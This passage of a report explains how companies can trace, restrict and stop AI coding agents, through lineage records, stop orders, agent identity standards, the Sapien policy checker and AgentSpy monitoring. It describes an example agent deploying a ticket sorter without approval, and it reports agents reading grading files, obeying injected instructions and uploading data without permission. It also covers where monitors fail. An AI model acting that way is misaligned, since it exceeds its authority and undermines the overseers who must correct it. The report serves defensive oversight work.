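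| Running a GPU job | A scheduler entry with the login and hours used | Yes | Yes, on GPUs it rents out | Only the command |
| Saving a checkpoint | A new, large file | Yes | Yes, in storage it provides | Only the command |
| Creating a login | An entry in the identity system | Yes | Yes, for its own accounts | Only the command |
| Scheduling a task | An entry in the scheduler | Yes | Yes, in a scheduler it runs | Only the command |

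The employer can see the most, but only if it collects these records, which are usually spread over half a dozen systems. The cloud provider knows that a customer used a GPU for two minutes and then saved a three-gigabyte file, but it usually doesn't know why.

The model provider receives the text that passes through its model, including the coding agent's commands and their output, so it could follow the agent as it built the ticket sorter. But the sorter runs on a different model, on the company's own computers, and sends nothing to that provider. Once the session ends, the provider cannot tell whether the sorter is still running.

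### The lineage record

A lineage record brings these traces together and links each item to what created it and on whose authority. The entry for the sorter's checkpoint might look like this:

```
id:          checkpoint-1
created_by:  run-1
made_from:   labels-1, script-1, base-model-1
authority:   request-1
owner:       the engineer
created_at:  14:20
location:    the project's model folder
fingerprint: 7c1e...
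used_by:     schedule-1
```

The fingerprint is a short code computed from the file's contents, which lets the company find exact copies. `request-1` is the engineer's original request. The whole job produces these links:

| Item | Created by | Made from | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| `session-1` (coding agent) | The engineer | | `request-1` |
| `search-1`, `search-2`, `search-3` | `session-1` | | `request-1` |
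| `labels-1` | `session-1` | Old tickets, labelling model | `request-1` |
| `reviewer-1` | `session-1` | | `request-1` |
| `script-1` | `session-1` | | `request-1` |
| `run-1` | `session-1` | `labels-1`, `script-1`, `base-model-1` | `request-1` |
| `checkpoint-1` | `run-1` | `labels-1`, `script-1`, `base-model-1` | `request-1` |
| `login-1` | `session-1` | | None found |
| `schedule-1` | `session-1` | `checkpoint-1`, `login-1` | None found |

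The last two items have no authority because the agent never asked for approval to deploy the sorter. Software can find a gap like this without understanding what a ticket sorter is.

The "created by" links lead from a session to everything it started, which the company needs to find in order to stop it. When something turns out to be faulty, the "made from" links lead to whatever was made from it. If the labelling model confused refunds with complaints, these links would lead from the labels to the checkpoint and then to the schedule. They would also lead to a second model that a colleague had fine-tuned from the same checkpoint months later, in a session with no other connection to this one.

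The systems that do the work should write the entries, not the agent. The GPU scheduler can refuse any job that doesn't name a session, and the identity system can do the same for logins. To make later changes visible, each entry can include a fingerprint that also covers the one before it:

hₙ = H(eₙ, hₙ₋₁)

Here eₙ is the new entry, hₙ₋₁ is the previous fingerprint and H is the function that computes fingerprints. If someone edits an old entry, its fingerprint no longer matches, and neither do any of the later ones. This protects only entries that were written, so an action that no system logged will still be missing from the record.

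### What a stop order reaches

Suppose the company wants to stop everything that came from `session-1`. Software can follow the links and act in this order:

1. End the session and any subagents still running, so that they can't create anything else.
2. Disable `login-1`, which cuts the sorter off from the ticket database.
3. Remove `schedule-1`, then end any copy of the sorter that is still running. In the opposite order, the scheduler might start another.
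4. Cancel `run-1` if it hasn't finished, block other software from loading `checkpoint-1`, and withdraw `reviewer-1`. The company should keep a copy of the checkpoint and labels in case it needs to investigate.

The order can't retrieve the 5,000 tickets the agent sent to the labelling provider. The company can ask the provider to delete them, but Reid and colleagues point out that an organisation can no longer act alone once its agents deal with systems that others govern.

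Copies inside the company can also remain. Colleagues who downloaded the project may keep using their own copies of the reviewer until they next update. A checkpoint copied to a laptop remains usable there unless the system includes the laptop's records. Disabling a login may also take time to work, because a program can hold an access token, a temporary digital pass that the database accepts until it expires. If the token lasts ten minutes, the sorter could run twice more before it expires.

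The entry for `schedule-1` should also link to its output, so that the company has a list of the tickets the sorter handled and can correct any that were misdirected.

### Giving agents their own identities

These links depend on knowing which agent did what. If the coding agent uses the engineer's login, the scheduler's log shows that the engineer scheduled the sorter, even though the agent did. Darinor's *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (2026) describes the same problem with a customer list. The log shows an employee making a legitimate export at 2 a.m., but doesn't show that an agent made it by following instructions on a web page.

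The OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, recommended in October 2025 that delegated authority replace this kind of impersonation, according to Darinor. OAuth, a standard that lets a program use part of a person's access without having their password, already supports such delegation. Since 2020, an OAuth extension has allowed one token to name both the person, in a field called `sub`, and whoever is acting for them, in a field called `act`. With such a token, the scheduler could record that the coding agent created the job on the engineer's behalf.

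The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, is working on more detailed rules. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, July 2026) proposes that every agent have exactly one identifier and credentials that expire. Under the proposal, those credentials must never enter the language model's context, since malicious text there could cause the model to reveal them. A separate authorisation server must also issue permission for an action, so a click on "allow" in the agent's own window isn't enough.

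The draft also lists what an audit log must contain: the agent, the person or system it acts for, the resource, the requested action, the decision, the time, a number linking related events, any risk assessment, and any later withdrawal of access. These fields would show what the sorter did in the ticket database. They don't include what created the sorter or which data went into it, so a company would have to add the two kinds of link itself. An IETF working group has since adopted the draft and replaced it with its own version, as the record for Kasselman and colleagues shows, but that version is not yet a standard.

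A subagent's identity could refer to a piece of software or to one running instance of it. Flanagan (2026) reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that a joint session at the IETF's San Francisco meeting discussed this distinction, which OAuth's users haven't always made. If a company starts the same reviewer agent 39 times, it could treat the runs as one agent or as 39. The company can usually assign permissions to the agent's definition, but it may need to stop one particular run, so the lineage record should identify both.

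Long chains are harder. Kolhe (2026), in *Control the Chain, Secure the System*, argues that by the third handover, an ordinary OAuth token has no cryptographic link to the user or agent that began the chain. Kolhe works for Okta, which sells identity software, but the gap is real enough that other people are trying to fill it. Some newer token formats let each agent add a signed restriction without being able to remove earlier ones, so permissions can only shrink:

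P₀ ⊇ P₁ ⊇ P₂ ⊇ …

This would enforce the rule that a subagent can't have more access than its parent, even when the two run on different companies' systems. In March 2026, no major identity provider supported these formats directly. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu and Xue, 2026) instead combines existing OAuth extensions to cover several handovers. *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (Sweeney, 2026) proposes that withdrawing one credential should immediately withdraw those below it, similar to the stop order above.

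The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is planning a demonstration project for agents inside companies. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asked in February whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only as long as a task. In the ticket example, each search subagent needs a temporary identity, and the sorter needs a lasting one with a renewal date. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

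In August, NIST's *Back to the Future* drew on those comments and argued that agents mostly bring back old security problems, such as shared logins and keys that never expire. NIST has not yet produced the practical guide it plans, and it still invites comments through its NCCoE project page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

### Checking each action before it happens

An identity system can check whether the coding agent is allowed to use the scheduler, but not whether this task needs it. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that writes a separate policy for each task and checks every tool call against it.

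Before the agent starts, Sapien gives a language model the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools, and the model writes the policy. It sees no emails, web pages or other outside material, so an attacker can't use those to influence the rules. For the ticket example, an invented policy in Sapien's notation might be:

```
(read_file + edit_file)* ||
(label_tickets@labels .
 (train_model(data=PREDICATE(uses_labels)) . test_model)*)
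```

The first line lets the agent read or edit files any number of times. The agent may also label the tickets once and then train and test models repeatedly. The name after `@` stores the labelling result, and `uses_labels` is a short piece of code that checks whether the training data came from that result. The policy doesn't mention `schedule_job`, so Sapien would refuse that call.

Sapien keeps track of how far the agent has got. If h is the sequence of calls so far and L is the set of complete sequences that the policy permits, it allows a new call c only if

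h·c·w ∈ L for some sequence w

The agent's actions must always form the start of a sequence that the policy allows it to complete. Sapien gives the agent a reason for each refusal, so the agent can try something else without interrupting the user. If the request refers to another document, such as a to-do list, Sapien leaves part of the policy blank and fills it in once the agent has fetched the document. The policy can call another model for questions that code can't answer, such as whether an email summarises a report accurately.

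Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien on the benchmarks AgentDojo (97 short tasks) and Toolathlon (108 longer tasks). They assumed that an attacker had taken complete control of the agent, and counted an attack as blocked only if no sequence of calls allowed by the policy could achieve the attacker's goal. They compared Sapien with a simpler policy that lists the tools an agent may use for each task.

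| Measure | List of allowed tools | Sapien |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo attacks blocked, across four models | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon attacks blocked, with Gemini 3.8 Flash | 32.4% | 64.6% |
| Average time for a Toolathlon task (548 seconds with no policy) | 577 seconds | 679 seconds |

The gap is larger on Toolathlon because the researchers wrote attacks that misuse tools the task needs, which a list of tools can't prevent. Agents completed slightly less work with Sapien. On AgentDojo, they finished one to five fewer of the 97 tasks than agents with no policy, depending on the model.

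On each benchmark, more than 80% of the attacks that got past Sapien depended on meaning, usually the content of something the agent was allowed to write. In the ticket example, Sapien could ensure that the agent trained on the file of labels, but not that the labels were correct.

Two limits matter more for coding agents. First, Sapien works best with narrow tools, because it is hard to tell from an arbitrary program's text what it will do. The researchers turned off Toolathlon's tool for running Python and required restrictions on terminal commands, but coding agents constantly use both Python and the terminal. Second, a vague request produces a loose policy. Given "Improve the sorting of support tickets", Sapien might well allow scheduling a new sorter as part of the job. Tiffany and colleagues suggest adding a separate confirmation step for high-stakes actions, which the company would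 need here.

### Recording what programs actually do

When an agent runs a script, its own log usually contains only the command and whatever the script printed, not the files the script opened or the computers it contacted. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records both from outside the agent. The paper cites a case disclosed by OpenAI in which an agent already had the data it needed but uploaded it to a public website without permission, just so it would have a web address to cite.

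AgentSpy runs the agent in a small virtual computer and records its network traffic and system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system. The recording covers every program that the agent starts, directly or through a script. If the coding agent ran its training script there, AgentSpy would show the script reading the labels and opening a new checkpoint file. If the script sent the job to a GPU on another machine, AgentSpy would show only the connection, and the company would need that machine's records to see what the job did.

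AgentSpy then reduces each run to the commands it ran, the files it used and the hosts (other computers) it contacted. For two runs, a and b, it compares each type separately:

sim(a, b) = Σ min(pₐ(r), p_b(r)) / Σ max(pₐ(r), p_b(r))

Here pₐ(r) is the share of run a's activity of that type that involved resource r. Suppose an agent normally contacts the labelling service 10 times and a software library twice. A run that contacts them 20 and 4 times has the same proportions, so the similarity is 1. If a run makes the usual 12 contacts plus 12 to an unfamiliar host, the similarity falls to 0.5/1.5, or about 0.33. A low score doesn't prove that anything is wrong, but engineers can use it to decide which run to inspect.

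Bühler and colleagues ran 77 tasks three times with each of three models, using OpenAI's Codex as the agent software. In 92.2% of comparisons, repeated runs of one task were more similar to each other than to a set that included a different task. The researchers then examined 88 combinations of task and model in which all three runs had passed every test, and found behavior that the test results had not revealed. In 16 of them, the agent had done something unrelated to the task, such as contacting an irrelevant service. In six, it had read the files used for grading.

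A second part of AgentSpy raises an alert when a single system call breaks a fixed rule, such as one against reading private keys. The researchers tested it with five kinds of malicious instruction, hidden in files meant to help the agent. The agent carried out the instructions in 18 of 25 runs, and AgentSpy detected 14 of the 18. The four it missed were all changes inside the agent's permitted folder that would do harm only at a later step. Saving a checkpoint or an agent definition can also be a permitted change that does harm only later, so rules about single calls are a poor substitute for a lineage record.

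AgentSpy raised no false alarms in the 32 runs where the agent did nothing malicious. This is encouraging but doesn't establish that the false alarm rate is low. Even if the true rate were about 9%, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no false alarms in 32 independent runs (0.91³² ≈ 0.05).

### The false-alarm problem

Even a much lower rate causes trouble when the thing to be detected is rare. Suppose a large company's agents run a million sessions in a year, and 1,000 of them launch a training run. A detector reads the text of every session, catches 99% of those that launch training and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

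Correct alarms: 99% × 1,000 = 990

False alarms: 1% × 999,000 = 9,990

Only 9% of the 10,980 alarms are correct. Checking them all at five minutes each would take 915 hours, almost six months of one person's working time. The staff would probably stop taking the alarms seriously long before they finished.

Text is also weak evidence of whether an agent has trained a model. An agent that fixes a training script without running it writes much the same text as one that runs it. The judge in PostTrainBench likewise had to infer from code whether an agent had broken the rules. A GPU scheduler provides more direct evidence, because it starts the job and records which login requested it and how long it ran.

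Many GPU jobs only run a model and don't train one. Suppose 5,000 of the million sessions use a GPU, including all 1,000 that launch training. The company could flag all 5,000, or use the text detector on only those sessions.

| Method | Training sessions found | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector on all sessions | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |
| Flag every session that used a GPU | 1,000 | 4,000 | 20% |
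| Detector on GPU sessions only | 990 | 40 | 96% |
| The same, if it wrongly flags 10% of other GPU sessions | 990 | 400 | 71% |

The last row is there because GPU sessions that don't train a model may still look a lot like training, so the detector would probably misclassify them more often. A record that the job saved a new checkpoint would settle many of these cases. The company also has to include the job lists of any fine-tuning services it uses, since those runs won't appear in its own GPU scheduler.

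The company doesn't need an alarm for every training run, because the sample policy allows short ones. It can compare its GPU jobs with the lineage record and review only those that have no entry or exceed their limit. If 980 of 1,000 training runs are recorded and within their limits, a person has to check only the other 20.

### Privacy and cost

The links that make a lineage record useful also make it intrusive. Flanagan points out that an agent's activity can reveal what a person wanted, the limits they set and what they were willing to delegate. Her example is a person who asks an agent for a flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. An employer that stored every prompt would have all of this in one place.

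Most of the lineage record doesn't depend on the prompts. To stop the sorter, the company needs the sorter's login, schedule and links, not the engineer's conversation with the agent. It can store the prompts separately, keep them for a shorter time, and require a reason before anyone reads them. Booth and colleagues propose tracing users' prompts to help judge whether an agent's action is safe, so storing them separately may slow some investigations.

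Outside services should receive even less information. Kasselman and colleagues recommend that services not log complete tokens, and their draft prohibits exposing a user's identity to services unrelated to the task. The company could give the labelling provider an identifier for the coding agent without sharing the list that connects it to the engineer. Flanagan is particularly worried about identifiers that let different services combine what they know about one person, so the company should use a different identifier for each provider.

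Companies often delete logs after a fixed period, such as 90 days. Applying that rule to a lineage record would delete the sorter's entry while the sorter was still running. The company should keep each entry for at least as long as the item it describes exists, but it can delete the details of a search subagent much sooner.

The lineage record for the ticket job takes only about a dozen short entries. Recording system calls produces far more data. Bühler and colleagues found no significant slowdown in any of 12 comparisons, but with ten runs on each side, they could have detected only a large one. Sapien made the long tasks 24% slower. On the short tasks, average times ranged from 12 to 62 seconds across models without Sapien and from 66 to 144 seconds with it. Most of the increase came from writing the policy, which took longer than the work.

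Applying all of these measures to a three-minute search would make little sense. A company could keep the lineage record for every session, use a system like Sapien where agents can reach customer data or create logins, and run new agent definitions through something like AgentSpy before sharing them with colleagues.
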